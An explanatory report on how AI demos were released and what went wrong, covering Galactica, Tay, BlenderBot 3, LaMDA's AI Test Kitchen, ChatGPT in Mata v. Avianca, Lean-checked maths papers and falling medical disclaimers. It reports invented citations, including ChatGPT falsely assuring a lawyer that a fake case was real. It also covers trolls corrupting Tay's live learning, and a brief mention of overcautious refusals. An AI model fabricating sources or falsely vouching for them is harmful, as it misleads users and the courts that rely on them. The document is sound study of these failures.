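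Such trials would probably have turned up the fake references, which scientists found within hours. They would have been less useful for learning what the wider public would ask. According to Taylor's account from a year after the launch, quoted in Willison (2023), one of the team's goals was to see what scientific questions people put to a language model and use them in later training. Taylor wrote that journalists instead asked about things outside the model's field. He called this a free goal for them, but added that the team "should have known better".

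The team had eight people, which Taylor estimated was about a tenth the size of other language model teams at the time. He wrote that they were overstretched and released a demo of a "base model without checks". A base model is one that its developers have not yet trained to give the kind of answers they want. The team had assumed good faith and expected people to accept the model's flaws if the demo came with disclaimers.

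Pineau put more weight on people's expectations. She said that Galactica was a research project and never a product, and that people suddenly expected to write their papers with it. She also described the launch as low-key, just a researcher's tweet and some code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. That is hard to reconcile with a public demo that Meta had encouraged everyone to try and a tweet in which its chief AI scientist promised whole papers. Both gave people some reason to expect a product. Pineau did concede that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations and that it had released Galactica without a guide to responsible use.

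At the time, machine learning engineer Omar Sanseviero asked Meta to state use cases and limitations more explicitly and to consider a licence that sets out permitted uses in detail. The AI Incident Database preserves his thread. Unlike a notice on a demo page, a licence also covers people who download the model, but someone has to enforce it.

### Whether the claims, the warnings or the errors caused the reaction

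The errors can't be the whole explanation. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also stated falsehoods confidently, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Pineau said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because Meta had trained it on scientific literature. But the two launches are only loosely comparable, because ChatGPT was a general chatbot, OpenAI had explained the weakness in its announcement, and most ChatGPT users were not scientists checking answers in their own field.

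The warnings don't seem to have caused the reaction or softened it. Bender cited them in criticizing Meta. They may have influenced people who never posted anything, but Meta did not publish a comparison of visitors who saw the warnings with those who did not. Accounts of those three days almost entirely describe people testing the demo rather than relying on it.

Eight critical remarks from academics and other experts, collected by The Algorithmic Bridge, are better evidence that Meta's claims mattered. Four were mainly about what Meta had called the model or said it could do. Mark Riedl, an AI professor at Georgia Tech, objected to the name. The biologist Carl Bergstrom complained that Galactica pretended to be a portal to knowledge, and David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI, wrote that language models should model language and not "knowledge". The fourth was Bender's joke. Only two,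 from Black and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, were mainly about false text that readers could not tell from true text. Greenhill wrote about cheating, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute joked that her job as a scientist still felt secure. The sample is small and was chosen for an article about overclaiming, so it probably somewhat overstates the claims' importance.

Ng suspected another cause was that many people already distrusted Meta because of its record with social media. He thought a smaller or more trusted company would have had an easier time. His example was Stability AI, which had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism. He didn't think the difference in treatment was necessarily unfair, because a company's track record matters and a large company can push a new product on far more people.

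Most plausibly, critics found their examples in Galactica's errors, and the claims made about the demo turned those examples into a scandal. If the demo had only offered to autocomplete scientific text, an article about bears in space would have been a joke. More modest wording would not have answered every objection, because a made-up paper with a real scientist's name on it would be just as misleading, especially once someone had copied it elsewhere without the warning.

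### Mathematics with a check attached, 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems but kept the model that had produced them private. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly. Unlike visitors to the Galactica demo, who saw whatever it produced, readers saw only the manuscripts OpenAI had chosen to publish. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the release covered roughly one in eleven.

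A sign error still got through, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of it. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Sign errors are hard to spot because they can be a single wrong character in a long proof.

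About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. An author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof in Lean. A checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, so a persuasive style has no effect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result.

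A disclaimer gives readers a reason to check an answer but doesn't help them check it. Lean code lets them rerun the check on their own computers without trusting OpenAI or following the proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal version could have issues, and readers could see which papers had a formal version. Galactica's warning was the same on an article about bears and an article about the speed of light. Lean code is closer to the case-by-case cue that Mishra and colleagues called for.

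None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. That fits OpenAI's warning but is weak evidence for it, because the three shared one error and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code.

A successful check proves the statement in the code, which may differ from the claim in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. The greater risk is a mistranslated statement that happens to be true, because Lean will then accept a proof of something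 other than the intended theorem.

The OpenAI papers have a simpler mismatch, in which the Lean code does not state the paper's main result. This was true of about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have wrongly concluded that the main result had been checked.

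An expert can compare the code for a short theorem with the paper in a few minutes, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The author thinks the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works.

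Running the check can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of code. When the company asked Xena's author to look at it, the author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker can also have bugs. Lean had one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof.

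Xena predicted that the OpenAI code would pass these tests, but more than a month after the release nobody had systematically run them on all of it. A proof that anyone can check protects readers only if somebody checks it. It still has a big advantage over a disclaimer, because one careful person can check a theorem for everybody and publish the result, while every visitor to a demo has to be suspicious separately.

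Lean can settle whether a theorem is correct, but people still have to judge whether the researchers behaved properly and whether the proof is useful to other mathematicians. In August 2026 mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results (Scientific American, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). The company replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but expect lasting damage if it is done badly.

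Keeping the model private also limited what outsiders could learn about it. In September, a group of mathematicians advising on AI had asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because they feared that the labs would get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, and it published the number of attempts, estimates of the computing used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But outsiders could not enter their own problems and see the model fail, which is how they had learned so much about Galactica in three days.

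No program can check most of what Galactica wrote, such as encyclopedia articles, the way Lean checks a proof. But a program can look up a reference's title and author in a library catalogue. If Meta had added that step to the demo, it could have flagged many of the invented papers and warned visitors which references to doubt. Visitors would still have had to read the real papers to find out whether they supported the text.

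## Tay, BlenderBot 3 and AI Test Kitchen: conversational demos

A chatbot demo gives visitors more influence over the output than Delphi or Galactica did. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so a visitor can use twenty messages to steer the bot towards a reply that no single question would have produced. Microsoft, Meta and Google each released an experimental chatbot and limited that influence to different degrees. In March 2016 Microsoft let anyone on Twitter talk to Tay, and withdrew it within a day. In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, behind a page of terms, and kept it online despite bad press. Later that month Google began admitting small groups of registered users to AI Test Kitchen, an app with three fixed tasks for its conversational model LaMDA.

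### Tay learned from whoever was talking to it

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team unveiled Tay on 23 March 2016. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, called it a research project, and Microsoft said its aim was to "conduct research on conversational understanding". Tay had its own Twitter account and imitated the style of a 19-year-old woman. Its website said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

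The mechanism described in that promise failed. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a Harvard student essay, explains that Tay used people's replies to refine its model of how conversations go. A bot that learns this way picks up friendly language from friendly users, but also slurs if enough users send them. Motherboard reported that within 24 hours Tay was posting racist tweets and denying the Holocaust.

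A chatbot that learns while it is live can carry one user's abuse into its replies to other people. Users can still provoke a chatbot that doesn't learn into repeating something vile, but the damage ends with that conversation. Tay also replied in public, so every bad answer was immediately published from a Microsoft account.

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised that Friday. He wrote that the tweets did not represent the company or "how we designed Tay", and that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better "anticipate malicious intent". He also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. Millions of young people there used it, and it had never faced the same abuse. Motherboard's writer thought this explained how Microsoft had overlooked Twitter's reputation for abusive language.

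Lee's account is incomplete. The slurs came from malicious users, but those users could shape Tay's later replies only because Microsoft had chosen to let it learn from strangers in real time. The comparison with XiaoIce suggests that the audience mattered, since the two bots had the same maker and a similar design. But they differed in language, country and platform, and XiaoIce's success with one audience was weak evidence of how another would behave.

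### BlenderBot 3 put the terms first and the learning later

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022. It could search the web and keep notes on what a user had told it, and its largest version had 175 billion weights. Visitors first saw a page that described the research and asked them to agree to the terms. According to Meta AI's blog post *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to be over 18 and acknowledge that the demo was "for research and entertainment purposes only" and "can make untrue or offensive statements". They also had to agree "not to intentionally trigger the bot to make offensive statements".

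Like Delphi's checkboxes, Meta's terms required visitors to accept a description of the demo's purpose, but they also required a promise about the visitor's own conduct. A box on the chat page labeled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research" was ticked by default, and users could untick it. A separate FAQ page described the model's risks and gave an email address for feedback.

Meta also wanted its chatbot to learn from conversations with the public, but not in real time. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in their technical report, *BlenderBot 3*, that they would collect conversations, train a new version on them in large batches, and study its safety before releasing it. One user therefore could not change the model that the next user talked to.

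This delay also gave the researchers time to look for people who were trying to corrupt the training data. They compared ways of removing abusive or deliberately wrong feedback in a test where half the users were trolls. With ordinary training, the error rate was 31%. The best method cut it to 12% by using each user's whole record as well as individual messages, since people who send one toxic message tend to send more. The method did not undo all the damage from trolls, but it did little harm when all the users were helpful. The error rate was then 5%, compared with 4% for ordinary training.

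During the conversation, BlenderBot 3 used two filters to check both the user's message and its own planned reply. One was a program that classified messages as safe or unsafe, and the other was a list of keywords that caught some unsafe messages the program missed. If either the message or the reply looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. It had prepared answers for self-harm and for medical subjects such as Covid. Changing the subject meant that a user with a sincere question about a sensitive topic got no answer, and Meta accepted that the bot would sometimes seem off-topic.

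Reporters soon found replies that had got through. The Media Leader's *Google opens waitlist to talk to AI chatbot* quoted BlenderBot 3 calling Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "creepy and manipulative". The Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* reported that the bot had begun making racist statements. Gizmodo wrote that it had not yet turned into "a raging racist", but annoyingly kept insisting to users that it was not one. These descriptions can all be true because the bot has a different conversation with every visitor, so Meta's counts are a better guide to how common the bad replies were.

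### What the thumbs-down button missed

Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside any reply. A thumbs-down opened a menu with five reasons: off topic or ignoring me, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, looks like spam or ads, and other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

Three days after launching BlenderBot 3, Meta had 260,000 bot messages from 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of the messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. The technical report gave different rates for inappropriate replies, 0.16% for the largest model and 0.04% for a much smaller one, based on only about 15 and 6 flagged messages. Shuster and colleagues warn that they collected the two sets of messages at different times.

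The 0.11% rate counts complaints, so it may not reflect how many messages were objectionable. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* covers a much larger set of conversations, from 5 August to 17 November, and compares users' flags with the opinions of paid raters. Three raters judged each sampled message, and the majority decided. The researchers also separated out "adversarial" conversations, about a quarter of the total, in which the automatic filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages.

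| Share judged inappropriate | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot messages, according to users' flags | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Bot messages, according to paid raters | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Users' own messages, according to paid raters | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |

The raters found about eleven times as many inappropriate replies as users had flagged. Of 2,272 messages that users flagged as inappropriate, the raters judged 46% to be good. Applied to all 2.76 million bot messages, these figures imply about 30,000 inappropriate replies, of which users correctly flagged perhaps 1,500, or roughly one in twenty.

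Users also flagged replies at almost the same rate in both kinds of conversation, although the raters found four times as many inappropriate replies in the adversarial ones. Some of that difference arises because an automatic filter sorted the conversations, but if users were reporting consistently, they should still have flagged more replies in the adversarial ones. Presumably people who were trying to provoke offensive replies saw little reason to flag them.

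Only 31% of users gave any feedback. In an interview, one participant told Behrooz and colleagues, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," and would not have rated anything until afterwards. An engaging conversation may therefore produce fewer reports than a dull one with the same number of faults.

Flags are even less useful for false statements. People can recognise an insult by reading it, but they can flag a false answer only if they already know or suspect that it is false. Someone who believes it might even click thumbs-up. Meta's menu also put "nonsensical" and "incorrect" together, so the published rate mixes obvious gibberish with plausible errors. A system that gives advice could therefore have a low flag rate even if its users were satisfied with false answers.

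The table also shows that the terms clearly did not keep hostile users out. Everyone in it had agreed not to deliberately provoke offensive statements, yet in a quarter of the conversations the raters found nearly one in four of the users' messages inappropriate. Some of those users may have been rude without trying to trick the bot, and others may have behaved better because of the terms. Nobody knows how many people were in either group, because Meta did not run a version without the terms.

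### Why Meta left the demo up

On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who later explained the closing of Galactica, wrote that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that public demos were important for building robust systems. Meta's researchers argued that they could not predict or simulate every conversation in the lab, and that paid testers did not reflect the public's variety. Pineau also defended the demo as open research that others could build on, and said the age limit and the terms helped protect users.

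The results support the first argument. The researchers retrained the safety filter with messages from the demo and tested the old and new filters on demo messages, using a score out of 100 that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The score rose from 51 to 98, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement because the unsafe replies in the test were all ones that the old filter had let through. On one older collection of hostile messages, the score fell from 86 to 79. Still, the demo had revealed a type of failure that years of paid testing had not covered.

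The public's conversations were more useful than its thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and paid raters supplied most of the reliable judgments about those conversations. The researchers trained a program to predict whether a reply was good or bad. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on about 94,000 public reactions, and 88.8% when trained on about 23,000 judgments from paid raters. Adding a cleaned-up version of the public's reactions to the raters' judgments raised accuracy only to 89.2%.

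Meta used both to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Meta also released more than 353,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, so other researchers could study the failures too.

BlenderBot 3 was still collecting conversations in November, when Meta closed Galactica. Both demos produced offensive or false statements and carried warnings about them. But Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as something to chat with for research and entertainment, and Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge. A made-up citation undermines Galactica's description more than an odd opinion about Zuckerberg undermines BlenderBot 3's. This may be why Meta could defend BlenderBot 3 but not Galactica, though the two demos also had different critics, with different things at stake.

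### AI Test Kitchen limited the task

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced AI Test Kitchen in May 2022. Pichai (2022) called its demos "quick sketches" and said they were not products. Thousands of Google employees had already tried LaMDA, and their testing had reduced its inaccurate and offensive answers. Google originally planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers, according to Quartz. By August anyone could join a waitlist, and Google admitted small groups of Android users in the United States first.

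AI Test Kitchen offered three tasks. In "Imagine It", users named a place and LaMDA described it. In "List It", they typed a goal and LaMDA broke it into steps. "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" was an open-ended conversation about dogs in which LaMDA took the role of a tennis ball. Google (2022) said the dog conversation tested whether LaMDA could stay on topic when users tried to change the subject.

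Google also warned users that LaMDA might display inaccurate or inappropriate content, and Tech Newsday described a prominent disclaimer across the top of the screen. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and filters blocked sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content.

Narrowing a chatbot's task removes many possible answers before anyone sees them, so it protects users whether or not they are paying attention. If a chatbot discusses only dogs, it cannot give someone bad advice about a tenancy or a tax return. A warning leaves the range of possible answers unchanged and relies on the user to work out which ones to doubt.

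How much protection this gives depends on what the designers narrow. The dog conversation limited the subject but let people type whatever they liked. "Imagine It" limited what people could type: a reporter for Gizmodo in Australia could enter one prompt and then had to choose from prompts the AI suggested. "List It" limited the form of the answer but not the subject. The reporter asked it how to fly to the Moon, whether Donald Trump paid taxes and how to delete a Twitter account. The instructions for deleting the account seemed "fairly accurate" to the reporter.

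"List It" was therefore a general advice tool with a small text box. A list of steps looks practical and complete, so a user might not notice a missing or invented step. For this task, Google still depended on its filters, its disclaimer and the user's judgment.

Google had steered the model towards dogs without making other subjects impossible, so the limit on subjects was also softer than a menu would have been. Gizmodo's reporter tried several times to talk about cats and gave up. In another session, the reporter could not get LaMDA to say it might not be a tennis ball, but later got it to say it was a dog. A BBC reporter got the reply "Sorry, not sure what to say, but anyways…" before the conversation returned to its set theme. These lapses were harmless, but they happened under friendly questioning by journalists.

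AI Test Kitchen sessions were also short. Gizmodo's reporter got five or six prompts into the dog conversation before it ended, while the average BlenderBot 3 conversation contained about twelve replies from the bot. Even if the two models had been equally prone to bad replies, a session half as long would have had about half as many chances for one and given the user less time to lead the model toward one.

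### LaMDA and the appearance of a mind

Before the app opened, LaMDA was famous because Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, had claimed that it was sentient. Google strongly denied this and put Lemoine on leave after he published his conversations with the model. Curtis and Savulescu observe in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* that LaMDA certainly seemed in those conversations to think it was a person with desires and emotions.

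The case matters for prototypes because Lemoine was well informed. He worked on AI at the company that had built the model, so he would have learned nothing new from a notice that he was talking to an AI. A warning about inaccurate content would have addressed his belief only if he had applied it to LaMDA's statements about itself.

LaMDA's statements that it was sentient were poor evidence of sentience. Lemoine had told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and a language model is likely to continue such a remark by agreeing. Shuster and colleagues warned that BlenderBot 3 could also give a "superficial appearance of being sentient" because it imitated messages written by people.

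Google's earlier presentation had not helped, because it described a program's output in terms of a mind. When Google (2021) introduced LaMDA, it said that the model "understands quite a bit about the planet Pluto", which is a common way of speaking. Presenting LaMDA as a tennis ball that talks about dogs is much better, since few people will take a tennis ball's account of its inner life seriously. The BBC's reporter wrote that Google did not seem to want LaMDA "to be taken seriously, yet".

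The narrow tasks also prevented most users from repeating Lemoine's conversation, which was a real drawback because the public could not examine the behaviour in dispute. Gizmodo's reporter concluded that LaMDA was probably not sentient but that the demos made it hard to tell. The app's modest presentation did not keep the dispute out of press coverage. Engadget's headline was *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*.

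### Why the outcomes are hard to compare

Tay caused a scandal within a day, BlenderBot 3 caused embarrassment, and AI Test Kitchen received mostly amused reviews. These outcomes alone do not show that each added restriction made a chatbot safer, but some effects do follow from the designs. BlenderBot 3 could not learn slurs from one user and repeat them to another the same day, because its weights did not change during the demo. The AI Test Kitchen app did not give most users a way to have a long argument about politics.

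The effects of the notices and the waitlist are much less certain, because they depend on how people responded, and the audiences were very different. Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay. Meta attracted BlenderBot 3's first users with a small advertising campaign. Google's users signed up with their Google accounts and waited for a place, which may have put off people who only wanted to cause trouble. The models also differed, with six years of research separating Tay from the other two.

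Press attention distorts the comparison further, because reporters look for striking replies rather than rates. If the raters' figure of 1.1% applied to BlenderBot 3's first 260,000 messages, about 2,900 were inappropriate, and a few screenshots were enough for a week of headlines. AI Test Kitchen could have had the same rate of bad replies and still attracted less criticism because fewer people were using it. Google does not appear to have published rates that would show whether it did. By 2022 reporters could also cite Tay as an example of a chatbot turning racist, and several did so in articles about the newer demos.

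A randomised comparison would be needed to separate the effects of the notices from those of the narrow tasks, as with Delphi's wording. Paid raters would have to judge the replies, because users leave so many bad ones unflagged.

Google opened Bard in March 2023 with a waitlist, as it had with AI Test Kitchen, but Bard was a general chatbot and wasn't limited to narrow tasks. Fortune's *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot* (2023) described the company as scrambling to catch up.

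## ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta closed the Galactica demo. OpenAI called the chatbot a research preview and let the public use it for free. AI Test Kitchen had limited people to three tasks, but ChatGPT would attempt almost any task, including answering legal and medical questions. Three months later, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

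### What OpenAI expected and what it told users

OpenAI's staff did not expect much of ChatGPT. According to Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, they saw it as a more polished version of two-year-old technology and as a way to find its flaws by collecting feedback. The launch consisted of a blog post and one tweet from the chief executive, Sam Altman. Some of OpenAI's safety staff did not know about the launch. Liam Fedus, OpenAI's head of post-training, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that the model "couldn't even do arithmetic". A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

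ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and explained why they were hard to prevent. Human trainers had written sample conversations and ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI had trained the model to produce replies that they would rank highly. That process had no source of truth to check the replies against. More cautious training made the model decline questions that it could answer correctly. Even good sample answers could mislead the model, because they were based on the trainers' knowledge, which did not always match the model's.

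The same post claimed that ChatGPT could "admit its mistakes" and "challenge incorrect premises". In its example, OpenAI asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. An older model accepted the premise, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506. A reader could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT would admit an error in an earlier answer if asked about it.

### What the label promised and how it faded

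The label "research preview" suggested that the system was unfinished and that OpenAI wanted to learn from its users. OpenAI asked people to report bad answers, especially harmful ones in ordinary use, and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits. It promised free use "during the research preview" but didn't say when the preview would end or what standard ChatGPT had to meet before then. AI2 had asked people not to use Delphi's answers in real decisions, but OpenAI's post included no such request for ChatGPT.

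Reporters mostly accepted the description of ChatGPT as a research preview. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* called it an early demo. OpenAI managers told staff not to frame the release as a product launch, and some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. But Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* adds that Altman had a commercial reason for the release, since he hoped to beat a competitor to market.

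By April 2023 the "research preview" label no longer made much sense. A copy of OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) from that month still says that use is free during the research preview, but it also links to ChatGPT Plus, the paid subscription, and OpenAI had filed the post under "Product". The current version keeps the old sentence below a banner saying that ChatGPT has "evolved substantially since then". It gives no end date for the preview, so the label seems to have gradually fallen out of use as the business grew.

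### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the Colombian airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Steven Schwartz did the research. He had about thirty years' experience but practiced in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

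Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. It produced a general discussion that cited no cases and concluded that the deadline had been paused. He then asked it to "provide case law", to "show me specific holdings" and to "show me more cases". Each time it made up cases, much as Galactica had made up papers.

The best known of the invented decisions was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. It listed real appeals judges, and its docket number and citation belonged to other cases. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The decision opens with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then turns to Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking. Another invented decision, Petersen v. Iran Air, cites itself as a precedent.

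A careful reader could have noticed some of this without a law library. But Schwartz had only excerpts of the cases when he wrote the brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed it, checked the style but read none of them.

On 15 March 2023, two weeks after LoDuca filed the brief, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to supply copies. The two lawyers responded with ChatGPT's excerpts and did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May.

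Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the others were fake, but asking it about its own answer did not verify the cases. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them in standard legal databases. According to Finance Colombia, the reply about Varghese began "Upon double-checking" and said that the case "does indeed exist".

The evidence that this false reassurance led to the filing is poor. In May, Schwartz presented the exchange as proof that ChatGPT had misled him. In June, he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel held the changing story against him.

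Schwartz did try to verify Varghese by looking for the full decision, but he could not find it and did not tell the court. Castel could not establish whether he searched before the March brief or before the April filing. Schwartz testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. Failing to find the case was a much more specific warning than a notice about possible errors, but he dismissed it because he believed he was using a search engine.

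On 22 June, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name was on a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He based his finding of bad faith on what the lawyers did and what they avoided finding out, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

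At the hearing, Schwartz said, "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had warned about false answers on the day of the launch, but Castel did not mention in his findings whether Schwartz had seen the warning. According to Legal Dive, one of OpenAI's lawyers had called ChatGPT a helpful starting point for legal research, while cautioning that it could be inaccurate.

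### More than two thousand court cases

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Willison (2025) recalled having "naively assumed" that the Mata story would teach lawyers not to repeat the mistake. When he wrote this, two years after the story, a database run by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin listed 116 cases. It listed 1,434 in May 2026 and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, the latest count in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

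*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI made up. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged, but it doesn't include fake citations that nobody noticed. Charlotin started the list in April 2025, so some of its early growth came from finding older cases.

It also includes errors by people other than lawyers and from tools other than ChatGPT. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 US entries available in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries named a tool. About half of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and some named products made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that reported error rates of 17% to 33% for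 specialist products.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Some of the fall may be due to a delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 that Charlotin had recorded for the fourth quarter, so some of the added decisions were probably from earlier quarters.

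Courts have become less patient. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal work. But Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI research that no one challenged, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the count.

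### The decline of disclaimers in medical answers

A patient who asks ChatGPT about a symptom has no opposing lawyer to check the sources, so a disclaimer in the answer may be the last warning before the patient acts on the advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models include such disclaimers.

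The researchers collected 500 health questions of the kind people type into search engines, 100 in each of five areas. Between February and April 2025, they asked each of 17 models every question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. A recommendation to see a doctor did not count.

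| Maker | 2022 models | 2023 models | 2024 models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7% | | GPT-4.5 0% |
| xAI | | Grok Beta 6% | | Grok 3 0% |
| Google | | | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| Anthropic | | | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |
| Average of all tested | 26.3% | 12.4% | 7.5% | 0.97% |

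The table leaves out models whose rates the paper's text doesn't give separately. The years refer to the models, not the tests, which all took place in 2025. The rate fell at all four companies shown, so a change in the mix of companies from year to year doesn't fully explain the decline.

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly reflects its answers on one subject, mental health. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most cautious OpenAI model in the study, and it included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its mental health answers. Its average in the other four areas was about 13%, and it included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety, such as whether two drugs were safe together.

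Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and reported that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second number is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the mammograms and skin images. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

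The researchers accessed the models through the interface for programmers, so their results do not cover notices on the companies' websites. ChatGPT's site has a permanent notice that it can make mistakes, which other researchers have since tested. OpenAI may have regarded this notice as a substitute for a warning in the answer, but a general notice under the chat box is easier to overlook.

### Why the disclaimers declined

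Disclaimers may have become less common because the models improved. On the medical images, the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models also tend to be more accurate, and they could have lost their disclaimers for an unrelated reason. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause because they could not see how the companies had trained their models.

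Companies may also have dropped disclaimers to compete for users. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at MIT, suggested in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so use the chatbots more. This is a plausible motive, but his suggestion does not show that any company acted on it.

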